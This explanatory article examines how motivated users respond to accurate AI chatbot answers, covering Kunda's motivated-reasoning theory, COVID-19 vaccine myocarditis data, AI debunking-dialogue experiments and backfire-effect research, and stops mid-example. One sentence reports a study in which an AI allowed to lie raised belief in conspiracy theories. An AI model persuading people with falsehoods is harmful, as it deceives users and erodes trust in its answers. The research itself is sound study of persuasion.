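# What motivated users do with accurate AI answers: belief change, resistance and selective use

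## From a correct answer to a changed mind: the steps and the terms

People often ask AI chatbots about matters on which they already prefer one answer, such as whether a vaccine is dangerous, whether immigrants commit more crime, or whether their own party managed the economy better. The chatbot often answers correctly, but that does not determine whether the person believes the answer or what they do with it. Psychologists studied these questions for decades using articles and scientific reports. They call the central phenomenon motivated reasoning, which means seeking, judging or interpreting evidence to reach the conclusion one wants rather than the most accurate one. A motivated user is someone who asks a chatbot a question while preferring one answer.

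The standard account comes from the psychologist Ziva Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), which separates two goals that people bring to a question. People with an accuracy goal want the right answer and reason in whatever way seems most appropriate, while people with a directional goal want a particular answer and reason in whatever way is most likely to produce it. A directional goal affects reasoning mainly through memory. For example, students who want to believe they will do well recall their past successes more readily than their failures and build a theory on those successes, without noticing that they also know enough to build the opposite theory. They feel that they have reviewed the evidence fairly, which Kunda called an "illusion of objectivity".

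The wish to seem objective also limits people's bias. They look for a justification that would persuade a neutral observer, and when they cannot find one they often accept the conclusion they dislike, so they believe what they like "only to the extent that reason permits". Kunda tested the idea with an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found it less convincing than women who consumed little. Men did not split in this way, which suggests that the difference among women did not simply reflect prior beliefs about caffeine. The women split only when the article described the danger as serious. In a later experiment by Sherman and Kunda, readers whose own habits made a study threatening to them rated its methods as less sound than other readers did, but they still distinguished its stronger features from its weaker ones.

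A chatbot is a program that writes replies to whatever a person types. It runs on a large language model, a statistical system that developers train on a vast quantity of text to predict which words come next, and then train further to follow instructions. Many chatbots also search the web before replying. The model writes a new reply each time, based on the question and the conversation so far, so it can address cases that no leaflet covers, such as a 19-year-old man who had one Pfizer dose, then caught COVID-19, and wonders about a second. A chatbot user can also choose the question and argue with the answer, whereas a published fact-check gives every reader the same answer to the same question.

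### The example: "Do COVID-19 vaccines cause myocarditis?"

Myocarditis is inflammation of the heart muscle. The question makes a good running example because the true answer contains something unwelcome to both sides of the vaccine dispute. In late 2026 an accurate reply could read:

> Yes, the Pfizer and Moderna mRNA COVID-19 vaccines can cause myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. It is rare. US regulators estimate about 8 cases of myocarditis or pericarditis (inflammation of the heart's lining) per million doses in people under 65, and about 27 per million in males aged 12 to 24, the group at highest risk. In most groups, COVID-19 itself causes myocarditis more often than the vaccines do. The clearest exception is men under 40 after a second Moderna dose. Studies disagree about young men after a second Pfizer dose. Most patients recover, but some still show signs of heart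 injury on scans months later, and doctors do not yet know what those signs mean.

The two rates come from a warning that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2025) required both manufacturers to include on their labels. The agency counted insurance claims in the first seven days after a dose of the 2023–2024 vaccines. The rates are unadjusted, so they may include some cases that would have happened anyway.

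Martina Patone, a statistician at Oxford, and colleagues compared the risk of myocarditis after vaccination and after infection in nearly 43 million people in England who had received at least one dose by December 2021. Infection before vaccination raised the risk about 11-fold over the following 28 days, according to American Heart Association News' *COVID-19 infection poses higher risk for myocarditis than vaccines* (2022), and the risk was about half as large in people who caught the virus after a dose. *Vascular and inflammatory diseases after COVID-19 infection and vaccination in children* (Sampri, Shi, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) has the best English figures for children, based on the records of almost 14 million people under 18. The table compares the two studies in extra cases per million people.

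| Group in England | Vaccine and dose | After the dose | After infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men under 40 | Pfizer, first | 4 | 16 |
| Men under 40 | Moderna, first | 14 | 16 |
| Men under 40 | Moderna, second | 97 | 16 |
| Women under 40 | Moderna, second | 7 | 8 |
| Women 40 and over | Pfizer, first | 3 | 51 |
| Under 18, both sexes | Pfizer, first | 8.5 | 22.4 |

The row for under-18s covers six months and includes pericarditis, while the others cover 28 days and myocarditis alone. Even so, the figures clearly vary by age, sex and dose. The second Moderna dose produced 97 extra cases per million in younger men and 7 in younger women. In younger men, second doses of the other two vaccines in use in England, Pfizer's and AstraZeneca's, produced 11 and 14 extra cases per million (Medical Xpress, 2022), slightly fewer than the 16 for infection.

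The risk within the "under 40" group is concentrated at its younger end. *SARS-CoV-2 Vaccination and Myocarditis in a Nordic Cohort Study*, which covered 23 million residents of Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden, found that a second Pfizer dose multiplied the rate of myocarditis by about five among males aged 16 to 24, and a second Moderna dose by about fourteen. The Hospitalist reported that the risk for this group was higher after either vaccine than after infection. An honest answer has to leave this comparison unresolved, because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found the opposite in American boys aged 12 to 17: roughly 56 to 65 cases of myocarditis or pericarditis per 100,000 after infection, against 27 to 36 after a second dose.

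The newest large study, led from SUNY Upstate Medical University, compared the records of about 4 million Americans aged 16 to 25. McCrear (2026) reports in *Unvaccinated COVID-19 Infection Tied to Higher Myocarditis Risk* that myocarditis was 85% less common in vaccinated people who had never had COVID-19 than in unvaccinated people who had. The study does not settle the question, because many vaccination records were missing and infected patients undergo more tests, which can inflate the count of myocarditis after infection. The team also found no significant increase in myocarditis after vaccination, which seems at odds with the FDA's warning about this age group. The researchers' advice to doctors is sounder than the 85% figure. CIDRAP's *mRNA COVID vaccine linked to lower risk of myocarditis in teens* quotes them recommending that absolute and relative risks be presented together.

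The comparison is also weaker now than it once was. Adam Finn, a professor of paediatrics at Bristol, pointed out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study looking at myocarditis* that the English data on children describe earlier, harsher strains and children with little or no immunity, whereas most children now have had the infection at least once. The infection figures also apply only to people who catch the virus, while everyone who takes a dose faces the vaccine's risk.

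### Where a preference can enter

The wording of a question can favor one answer before the user sees any evidence. "Do COVID-19 vaccines cause myocarditis?" leaves the answer open, while "Why did regulators hide vaccine heart damage?" presumes both harm and a cover-up, and "Isn't COVID far worse for your heart than the vaccine?" suggests that the vaccine is the safer option. A chatbot can answer all three truthfully and still give each user a different set of facts.

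The user must then decide whether to believe the source, which includes the chatbot, the company behind it and the health authorities whose figures it passes on. Officials have contradicted one another about COVID-19 vaccines. In November 2025 Vinay Prasad, then head of the FDA's vaccine centre, told staff in a memo that the vaccines had killed at least ten children. Senator Ron Johnson released the staff's review of 96 reported child deaths in May 2026, and the physician Jake Scott argued in CIDRAP's *Manufacturing a scandal* that the review does not support Prasad's memo, while accepting that fatal cases are "rare but real". In November 2026 Johnson released a further memo, on people aged 18 to 24, in which FDA reviewers judged 3 of 88 reported deaths "possibly" related to the vaccines, according to KFIZ's *Chairman Johnson Releases Internal FDA Memo on COVID-19 Vaccine Deaths* (2026).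 A user who doubts official sources is not necessarily biased, but one who trusts the FDA only when it warns, or only when it reassures, is more likely to be.

Psychologists have the most evidence on the step of accepting the fact. In a 1979 experiment that Kunda reviewed, Lord, Ross and Lepper showed supporters and opponents of capital punishment two studies, one concluding that it deterred crime and one that it did not. Each side criticised the study it disliked, citing small samples or missing controls. Yet after reading a single study, and before the experimenters supplied any criticisms, both sides had moved towards its conclusion. People accepted unwelcome evidence when they had no objection ready, and a chatbot user can ask for an objection in the next message.

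Users usually have to draw their own conclusion from a fact, and preferring one conclusion can lead them to use good rules of reasoning as well as bad ones. Ginossar and Trope gave people a puzzle about a hit-and-run in which a witness said that the car was green. Most people ignore the share of green cars on the road when they judge such testimony, but participants told to answer as the lawyer for the green-car company took it into account. (Kunda cautioned that the role may simply have made them think harder.) Likewise, a supporter of vaccination will want to know how many doses were given for a reported number of cases, and an opponent will recall that not everyone catches COVID-19. Both points are correct, but it is biased to remember only one. Different conclusions do not prove that anyone reasoned badly, since a man of 20 and a woman of 60 can read the same answer and sensibly make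 different choices.

A person may reach a sound conclusion without changing their attitude. They can come to accept that infection is a greater danger to the heart than vaccination and still oppose vaccine mandates, because their opposition rests on a view about bodily freedom. Finally, the user may repeat the answer to others and will probably shorten it. The shortened version can be true but incomplete. For example, English researchers reported in *OpenSAFELY* that every case of myocarditis or pericarditis in their study of children and adolescents occurred in a vaccinated person. They wrote in the same sentence that such cases were rare and that none of the patients died.

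Kunda's theory covers the middle of this sequence. Kunda excluded most research on which information people choose to look at, and tried to explain what people conclude rather than what they tell others. The theory therefore explains less about how chatbot users word their questions and repeat the answers, the two steps they control most.

### Belief, attitude and sharing

Experimenters measure these outcomes separately, and a result for one does not show what happened to the others. Belief is how likely a person thinks a factual claim is to be true. Researchers usually ask for a number from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and compare the change with that of a control group who talked about something else. The result depends heavily on which claim they ask about. Someone may put "vaccines can cause myocarditis" at 95, correctly, and also put "vaccines are riskier for most people's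 hearts than COVID-19" at 90. An experimenter who asks only about the first claim will miss the person's error about the second.

Attitude is how favourably a person regards a policy, group or politician. Researchers usually measure it by asking how much people agree with a statement such as "employers should be free to require vaccination", or by having them rate their feelings on a "feeling thermometer" from cold to warm. They measure sharing by asking people how likely they would be to pass a statement on, or by observing what they post. Asking is much cheaper, but people do not always do what they predict.

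Suppose three people receive the answer above. The first is a mother who had rated her belief that the vaccines were worse for her son's heart than the virus at 80. After reading the answer, she lowers her rating to 35 and asks which vaccine the clinic uses. The second, a man who regards all talk of vaccine injury as propaganda, decides that the chatbot is repeating some of that propaganda and still believes that the vaccines carry no risk to the heart. The third campaigns against vaccination. He believes the whole answer, so a researcher who measured only belief would count him as a success. But he posts only its first sentence, "Yes, the mRNA COVID-19 vaccines from Pfizer and Moderna can cause myocarditis", and his followers conclude that refusing the vaccine is safer for everyone's heart.

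There are four competing views about which of these reactions is typical. The first is that good evidence changes the minds of even committed believers when it addresses their own reasons. The second is that corrections can backfire, leaving people more convinced of the false claim than before. The third is that people accept the fact but keep their political attitudes. The fourth is that people use true facts to support false conclusions, through what psychologists call paltering, or misleading someone with true statements.

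## The view that good evidence moves even committed believers

The psychologists Thomas Costello and Gordon Pennycook and the cognitive scientist David Rand argue in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (*Science*, 2024) that many people keep false beliefs because nobody has given them a good enough reason to drop them. They tested this claim on conspiracy theories, which explain events as the secret work of powerful plotters. Psychologists had long treated belief in such theories as a standard example of resistance to evidence. The usual explanation is that believers get something from the theory, such as a sense of control or of being special, so counterevidence cannot change their minds.

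Costello and colleagues suspected that believers had simply been given poor counterevidence. They often know far more about their theory than the people who try to talk them out of it. Two believers in the same theory may also rely on different evidence, so a leaflet written for everyone may not address either person's reasons. A chatbot can respond to the reasons each person gives, on almost any popular theory.

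### How a debunking dialogue works

A debunking dialogue is a conversation in which a chatbot answers a person's own reasons for a doubtful belief with counterevidence. Imagine a man who thinks that officials covered up heart damage from the COVID-19 vaccines. In the researchers' procedure he goes through five steps:

1. He describes the theory in his own words and then gives his evidence. A friend developed myocarditis after a dose, he writes, and no doctor had mentioned the risk.
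2. The AI condenses his account into one sentence, such as "Health authorities knew that COVID-19 vaccines damage the heart and concealed it."
3. He rates his confidence in that sentence from 0 (definitely false) through 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true). He chooses 80.
4. The AI, which has his reasons and his rating, tries to persuade him that the theory is unsupported. It might accept that the vaccine could have caused his friend's illness, then point out that US regulators make the manufacturers print the risk on the label, which is an odd way to hide it. He answers, and the exchange runs for three rounds.
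5. He rates the same sentence again.

In the 2024 study, the researchers analysed only people who described a conspiracy theory and rated it at 50 or above before the conversation. The conversations lasted 8.4 minutes on average. A control group went through the same steps but talked with the AI about firefighters, the American medical system, or whether cats are better than dogs. The study needed this group because people who give a high rating once tend to give a slightly lower one the next time, whatever happens in between.

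### The 2024 results and the 2026 correction

In the study's first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more after a debunking dialogue than after a control conversation. Treated participants lost about 21% of their initial belief, and the control group lost about 1%. In the second experiment, which opened with a differently worded question, the gap was 12.3 points. The researchers contacted participants from the first experiment again after ten days and after two months and found that belief had not rebounded. The gap was still 12.7 points even assuming that everyone who skipped the follow-up had returned to their starting point.

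The AI, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, persuaded participants without making things up. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of its claims and rated 127 true and one misleading. Belief did not fall among the 1.2% of participants who named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret programme of mind-control experiments. That group was very small, but the result is reassuring because the AI had instructions to argue against whatever theory the person named.

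In June 2026 *Science* attached an expression of concern to the article, warning readers of a problem that the journal was looking into. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* reported that the researchers had applied their rules for screening participants inconsistently and that an error in merging files had added stray rows to the public dataset. The researchers gave the journal a corrected analysis and said that its results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size.

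The corrected files became public on 29 September 2026, in the archive *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. They contain 748 screened participants in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second. Of these participants, 2,044 gave ratings both before and after the conversation. The original abstract counted 2,190 people. The authors still put the reduction in belief at about 20%. As of early December 2026, *Science* does not appear to have published its own correction.

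Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College who was not on the team, told Retraction Watch for its article *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments. His remark is weaker evidence than a paper with figures that others can check. But the original team has also repeated the experiment, with new participants and a newer model, and found a gap of about 13 points between the treated and control groups. The central finding therefore no longer depends on the faulty dataset.

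### Which part of the conversation changes minds

The 2024 study did not establish why the conversations worked. People might have deferred to a machine that seemed neutral, softened because it was polite, or given in because it wrote so much. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) removed these features one at a time in two experiments with 2,193 American adults, whose initial belief averaged about 81. The first experiment used GPT-4 and the second used GPT-5.2.

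| Experiment | Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|---|
| First | Baseline: the usual debunking dialogue | 10.9 |
| First | AI informs and does not try to persuade | 11.6 |
| First | AI keeps its replies short | 13.8 |
| First | Participants know the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| First | Participants see the exchange as a debate | 11.9 |
| First | The rated sentence leaves out the person's evidence | 13.3 |
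| First | Participants rate their belief before giving their evidence | 10.3 |
| First | AI persuades without facts or reasoned argument | 3.8 |
| Second | Baseline: the usual debunking dialogue | 14.6 |
| Second | One message written for that person, with no dialogue | 11.8 |
| Second | Control: a conversation about something else | 1.4 |

In the first experiment, the only change that made a clear difference was barring the AI from using facts or reasoned argument, which cut its effect to about a third of the usual size. In the second experiment, the control group's belief fell by 1.4 points without any debunking, so the true effect of a conversation without facts may be even smaller.

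The effect did not depend on the AI seeming neutral. Belief fell by 9.1 points even among people who knew from the start that the AI would try to change their minds. In a separate experiment with 955 people, *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that the conversations worked about as well when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. People who distrust AI also change their beliefs, though they tend to change them less than people who trust it more.

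Friendliness seems to have contributed little. An AI told to inform rather than persuade dropped most of its attempts to build rapport but kept its evidence, and the effect did not shrink. An AI told to be brief did much the same. It wrote 588 words per conversation instead of 1,226 and made about a third fewer factual claims, yet belief fell at least as far as in the baseline group.

The single message matters most for ordinary use, since someone who asks a chatbot a question may read one reply and leave. Costello and colleagues estimate that it had 79% of the full dialogue's effect, with a plausible range from 58% to 101%. But the participant had just written out a theory and the evidence for it, so the AI could respond to those specific claims. Someone who types "Do COVID-19 vaccines cause myocarditis?" gives the AI much less information about what they believe and why.

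These comparisons can rule out only large differences. Most of the groups in the first experiment had between 127 and 164 members, enough to reliably detect a loss of six or seven points, more than half of the baseline effect, so disclosure or politeness could still matter a little. The instruction to avoid facts also changed what else the AI said. It used stories and emotional appeals instead, and 91% of its opening messages asked participants to think about the people affected by the events, such as the victims of 9/11. A person who has just set out detailed reasons may well find that irritating, and in one of the researchers' analyses such appeals were associated with slightly smaller falls in belief. Some of the gap between 3.8 and 10.9 points may therefore come from what the AI said instead of facts.

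Participants whose belief had fallen mostly credited the AI's evidence and logic, and far fewer mentioned its expertise or trustworthiness. Those whose belief had not changed complained of thin evidence and a lack of depth, and some thought the AI was biased.

### Elections, antisemitism and breaking news

Claims that fraud decided the 2020 US presidential election are a harder test than claims that the moon landing was faked, because giving up a belief in election fraud can put a person at odds with their party. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments before the 2024 election with 1,802 Republicans who endorsed such fraud claims. GPT-4 Turbo answered the person's specific claim in one version of the dialogue, and in another it also tailored its arguments to the person's values. The tailored version worked no better.

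The effects were small. The *Supplementary Materials for Dialogues on Democracy* report that belief that fraud had changed the result fell by 3.6 points more after a tailored dialogue than after a conversation about cats and dogs, and by 3.7 points more than after a conversation in which the AI rejected the claim without giving reasons. Participants became no more confident that officials would count the votes fairly in 2024. According to the abstract, the firmest deniers changed their beliefs the most, but most of the models in the supplement show no link between a person's starting belief and the size of the effect.

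Hopkins and colleagues found a much smaller effect than the 2024 *Science* study, in which participants who chose 2020 election fraud as their theory moved by 10.6 points. Partisan motive is a more likely explanation than problems with the sample, since every participant in the Hopkins study belonged to the party that had lost in 2020 and was about to contest the next election. The participants were recruited from Lucid, a survey company whose respondents tend to be inattentive, and in some groups about 15% quit before the end. But the *Science* study also used a Lucid sample and still found an effect of 11 points.

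Even so, facts can change this belief. In *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026), researchers gave Republicans a large volume of accurate and balanced information about elections. Their confidence in US elections rose substantially and stayed higher, as did their belief that the 2020 and 2024 elections were free of widespread fraud. *Reducing Conspiratorial Belief in 2020 Election Fraud Using ChatGPT*, a thesis reporting a much smaller test, found little or no change after three rounds of conversation. Its author concluded that short rebuttals rarely dislodge beliefs rooted in mistrust or party identity. But only 15 people in that experiment discussed election fraud, far too few to detect an effect of four points.

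Antisemitic conspiracy theories are also a hard case, but for a different reason: they are centuries old and bound up with prejudice. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues recruited 1,224 American adults who endorsed such a theory. A dialogue with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced belief substantially compared with two control conditions. The factual correction also led participants who began with an unfavourable view of Jews to see them more favourably. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, supported and published the study.

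All these theories had been around long enough for people to gather evidence against them. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) studied events so recent that little was known about them. They ran one experiment within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, and another about a week after a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Participants discussed the event with one of Google's Gemini models, discussed cats and dogs with it, or read a list of 15 checked facts.

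In both experiments, participants' belief in their own theories fell about 7 points more after the debunking dialogue than after the conversation about pets. The list of facts reduced belief by only about one point more than the conversation about pets did. This fits the claim that counterevidence works when it answers the reader's own reasons, although the dialogue also took more of participants' time and attention.

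The drop in belief after the Trump conversations is harder to explain by facts alone. Investigators had found no manifesto and no clear motive, and the AI relied less on evidence than in conversations about older theories. It spent more time urging patience while so much was unknown and recommending credible sources. Belief still fell by 7 points. The researchers suggest that belief in new theories may be easier to change because their supporters have little evidence either.

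The AI also got breaking news wrong, telling people in 34 of the Kirk study's conversations that Kirk had not been murdered. Excluding those conversations did not change the immediate results, but a user who caught such a mistake would have good reason to ignore the rest of what the AI said.

### Lower ratings and changed minds

Most believers still believed after a fall of 11 or 15 points. The average rating ended at 69.6 in the first baseline group of *Just the Facts* and 65.9 in the second, both well above "uncertain". Among people who had started above the midpoint, 16.5% in the first group and 23.1% in the second finished below it, compared with 1.5% in the control group, so the conversations clearly caused some people to change sides.

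The averages also combine very different reactions. In the first experiment, 1,058 people had an evidence-based conversation and then explained their final rating. Of these, 474, a little under half, kept the same rating or became more confident. Since the average fall across these groups was about 11 points, those who did lower their rating must have lowered it by roughly 20 points on average.

In terms of odds, someone who goes from 80.5 to 65.9 has cut the odds in the theory's favour from about four to one to about two to one. That would be the right response to evidence that is twice as likely if the theory is false as if it is true. The case against a faked moon landing is far stronger than that. But participants had only a few minutes and could not check most of what the AI told them, and it is sensible to discount unchecked claims.

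All of these results are self-reported, so participants may have lowered their ratings to please the researchers. Costello and colleagues reply that people in anonymous online studies rarely do this, and that a wish to please would be unlikely to last two months. The table provides stronger evidence against this explanation. Participants who knew in advance that the AI would try to change their minds had the clearest idea of what the researchers hoped to see, yet their ratings fell slightly less than the baseline group's. The AI that argued without facts also told people plainly that their theory was false, but their ratings changed very little.

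A lower rating might not mean weaker belief in the conspiracy if the sentence that participants rate includes their evidence. Suppose it reads "The government demolished the Twin Towers, because jet fuel cannot melt steel." A participant who learns that heat weakens steel long before it melts might lower the rating and still believe in the demolition. The researchers tested this by leaving the person's evidence out of the sentence, and belief still fell by 13.3 points. They also asked some people for a rating before asking for their evidence, in case writing out the reasons had inflated the first score. It had not, and belief fell by about the same amount.

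It is unclear how committed these believers were. They were paid volunteers from online survey panels, better educated and less religious than Americans in general. The researchers point out that people signed up without knowing that the study concerned conspiracy theories, and that few left when they found out (under 3% of eligible participants in the first experiment of *Just the Facts*). But people who sign up for a survey and type out their reasons are already somewhat willing to engage. Costello and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that they had not tested people who are active in conspiracy groups.

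In these samples, the effect was smaller among more committed believers but did not disappear. In 2024, people who called their theory extremely important to their worldview moved by only 5.8 points. In the second experiment of *Just the Facts*, the effect was 9.8 points among people who considered their theory very important and 14.7 among the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. People whose friends and family shared the belief still moved by 7.3 points.

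The claim that evidence moves believers is better supported than the claim that they have never met good counterevidence. If never having met good counterevidence fully explained their beliefs, people who had already heard many objections should have moved less than people who had heard few, but they did not. Costello and colleagues suggest that the earlier objections were the wrong ones. People who called those objections weak did move less, which could mean that nobody had ever argued well with them, or that they dismiss whatever they hear.

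Costello and colleagues rightly conclude that their results are hard to reconcile with a strong theory of motivated reasoning, in which wishes or loyalties blind believers to evidence. But Kunda's milder version, in which people need a justification for what they want to believe, fits the results and even predicts much of what they found, because a debunking dialogue attacks the justification that the person has just written down. The experiments also leave open whether the evidence has to be true. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that an AI allowed to lie can also raise belief in conspiracy theories.

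Outside the laboratory, people have to start the conversation themselves. The researchers put their chatbot online as DebunkBot, and Dollman (2025), in *Debunkbot Analysis*, examined what its visitors did. More than 30,000 people visited the site, but the great majority left without finishing a conversation. Of those who gave their politics, 68% leaned Democratic, and many had advanced degrees. About a third of those who finished refused to share their data, and Dollman suspects that this group includes the distrustful people researchers would most like to study. Among the others, 61% ended less certain of their theory, 23% did not change and 17% ended more certain. The site had no control group, so nobody can tell whether the chatbot caused the increase in that 17%.

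## The view that corrections backfire

Some people who talked to DebunkBot ended the conversation more certain of their theory than when they began. If the chatbot's evidence made them more certain, this is the backfire effect. A man who reads that COVID-19 vaccines can, rarely, inflame the heart and still thinks they carry no such risk has resisted the correction. It has backfired only if it made him more certain than he was before. A correction that backfires does harm instead of merely failing, so if this happened often, it would be better to leave many false beliefs alone.

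### The experiments behind the idea

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, studied mixed evidence rather than corrections. They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates about the death penalty and chose 24 firm supporters and 24 firm opponents. Each student read two conflicting studies of deterrence, which the researchers had invented, along with criticisms of the studies' methods. The students then rated how far their views had moved, on a scale from −8 to 8. Supporters reported becoming 1.5 points more favourable to the death penalty and opponents 1.7 points less, as Guess and Coppock (2020) recount in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* Psychologists use the term attitude polarization when two sides see the same evidence and move further apart.

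The political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge thought this evidence was weak, because the students had only said that their views had changed. For *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (2006), they had 262 students at Stony Brook University read four arguments for and four against gun control or affirmative action, mostly from campaign groups and political parties. They told the students to set their feelings aside and judge fairly, and measured their attitudes before and after the reading, with six questions each time.

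The students who knew most about politics, and those with the strongest views, could not judge the arguments even-handedly. They spent four to seven seconds (25–50%) longer on arguments they disagreed with. When Taber and Lodge asked students to write down their thoughts, they wrote far more about the arguments they disagreed with, and nearly all of those comments were hostile. In a separate task, students chose eight arguments to read from labelled sources, and knowledgeable opponents of gun control typically chose six from their own side. After students rated the arguments on affirmative action, the attitudes of the most knowledgeable third became about 27% more extreme. Students with little knowledge or weak views mostly did not become more extreme.

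Unlike those two experiments, *When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010) tested corrections, and its results made the backfire effect famous. In autumn 2005, Nyhan and Reifler gave 130 students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest a mock news report about a speech in which President George W. Bush hinted that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction before the US invasion. Some students read a version that added the CIA's finding that Iraq had no stockpiles and no programme to make them. In spring 2006 they ran a similar test on the claim that Bush's tax cuts had raised government revenue, correcting it with figures showing that revenue had fallen.

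| Claim | Group | Agreed, no correction | Agreed, with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq had the weapons | 33 conservatives | 32% | 64% |
| Iraq had the weapons | 97 others | 22% | 13% |
| Tax cuts raised revenue | 60 conservatives | 36% | 67% |
| Tax cuts raised revenue | 136 others | 31% | 28% |

In both tests, conservatives who read the correction were about twice as likely to hold the false belief as conservatives who did not. Nyhan and Reifler had predicted that backfire would appear in the group most attached to the claim, so they did not find it just by searching through subgroups. In 2006 they attributed the articles to either the *New York Times* or Fox News. The label made no clear difference, so conservatives' distrust of a liberal newspaper does not obviously explain the backfire.

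The same paper also reported two corrections that did not backfire. Nyhan and Reifler repeated the Iraq test in 2006 with a shorter news article and a simpler question, and the correction made conservatives less likely to believe that Iraq had the weapons. They also corrected a claim that appealed to liberals, that Bush had banned stem cell research. Centrists and conservatives accepted the correction, while liberals resisted it but did not become more convinced of the claim.

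The 2005 result also rests on very few people. The study split 33 conservatives between two versions of an article, so the difference between 32% and 64% is about five people. The question was also awkward, because it asked whether Iraq had the weapons "but Saddam Hussein was able to hide or destroy" them just before the troops arrived. The correction mentioned that he had destroyed chemical stockpiles in the 1990s, which a hurried reader could have taken as support for the second half of that statement.

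### Why a correction might backfire

Nyhan and Reifler favoured counter-arguing as the explanation. A supporter of the war reads that Iraq had no weapons and thinks of replies, such as that the inspectors missed some sites or that trucks carried the weapons over the border. If he thinks of enough replies, he ends up with more reasons to believe in the weapons than he had before reading the article. Taber and Lodge's students did argue with what they read. If Nyhan and Reifler are right, corrections should backfire more among people who know more about politics, because they have more to argue with. In Nyhan and Reifler's own data, however, political knowledge did not change how liberals and conservatives responded to the corrections.

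Threat to identity is a different explanation, concerning why people reject a fact rather than how they do it. Some beliefs mark a person as a member of a group, and giving one up can feel like disloyalty. If so, corrections should backfire most often on claims that people care a great deal about. Nyhan and Reifler found a hint of this in 2006, when the Iraq correction failed among conservatives who called Iraq the country's most important problem, but only eight people right of centre gave that answer.

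The familiarity explanation is that corrections backfire because of how memory works, not because of readers' politics or motives. People tend to believe statements they have encountered before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. A correction such as "The COVID-19 vaccine will NOT alter your DNA" repeats the false claim to deny it. Weeks later, a reader may remember the link between vaccines and DNA but forget the "not". The most often cited evidence for this is an unpublished experiment in which people who read a "myths and facts" flyer about the flu vaccine ended up less favourable to vaccination than people who had not seen it.

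### Attempts to repeat the results

In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2017), the political scientists Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter looked for backfire where it should have been easiest to find. They ran five experiments with more than 10,100 people and tested corrections on 52 issues, many of them highly polarized. None of the corrections backfired. According to Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018), corrections significantly improved accuracy on 85% of issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives. Poynter (2016), a journalism institute, reported that an early draft covering 36 issues had found one case of backfire. That case concerned weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, and the phrasing of the correction affected the result.

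Other teams also did not find backfire. *Processing political misinformation* reports two experiments in which belief in false claims stayed below its starting level after an explanation. Nyhan and Reifler themselves joined Porter and Wood for a further study, and they did not find backfire either.

Guess and Coppock's work on the death penalty shows how the 1979 experiment could have misled people. Guess and Coppock gave 118 participants the same mixed evidence and got much the same answers. Supporters reported moving 2.6 points towards the death penalty and opponents 3.1 points away from it. But these participants were one of six randomly assigned groups, and the other groups read different combinations of studies, such as two that found deterrence or two that found the opposite.

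Guess and Coppock found that both sides shifted their beliefs in the direction of the evidence. Among supporters and opponents alike, reading two studies in favour of deterrence instead of two against it raised belief in deterrence by about one point on a seven-point scale. Lord and colleagues could not make this comparison because they had shown everyone the same mixture of studies. When their students reported how far their views had moved, they may partly have been restating which side they were on.

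People were still biased in how they judged the evidence. As in 1979, supporters and opponents each thought the study that contradicted their view was worse conducted and less convincing. Evidently, people can think poorly of a study and still learn something from it.

Guess and Coppock ran two more experiments. In one, 2,122 Americans saw evidence for or against gun control soon after the mass shooting in Orlando in June 2016. In the other, 1,169 people saw videos about the minimum wage. Across all three experiments, 23 of the 24 main estimates were in the direction of the information. Only 11 were statistically significant, and the effects on gun control were small, so the experiments are better evidence against backfire than for easy persuasion.

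Guess and Coppock acknowledge that an average can still hide a minority who move the wrong way, so they used a statistical model to estimate how each participant would respond to information in favour of a policy. They reported that 93% would move towards the policy. *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)* records that ten reruns with newer software put the share between 97.7% and 99.6%. These estimates draw on the answers of similar participants, so they could miss an unusual individual, but they make it unlikely that the information backfires for a large group.

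The polarization Taber and Lodge found is harder to dismiss than the 1979 result, since they measured attitudes directly. But they had no comparison group that read nothing, and they tested policy arguments rather than factual corrections. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that mixed evidence sometimes makes moderate views extreme, but not often. Polarization also doesn't prove bias, since Benoît and Dubra (2016), in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, argue that it is consistent with an unbiased reading of the evidence.

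### How an unreliable question imitates backfire

If backfire is so rare, the studies that found it need another explanation. In *Searching for the Backfire Effect*, Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer (2020) suspected that the questions in those studies were unreliable. A question is reliable if people give much the same answer when they see it again. Many experimenters measure a belief with a single question, and people answer it differently from one day to the next because they misread it, hesitate between two numbers, or have never formed a firm opinion.

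Suppose 900 people half believe that Marmite, a British yeast spread, contains meat, and each person's real belief is 5 on a scale from 0 to 10. Because they have hardly thought about it, each is equally likely to answer 3, 5 or 7. A correction then lowers everyone's real belief to 3, and when asked again, each is equally likely to answer 1, 3 or 5.

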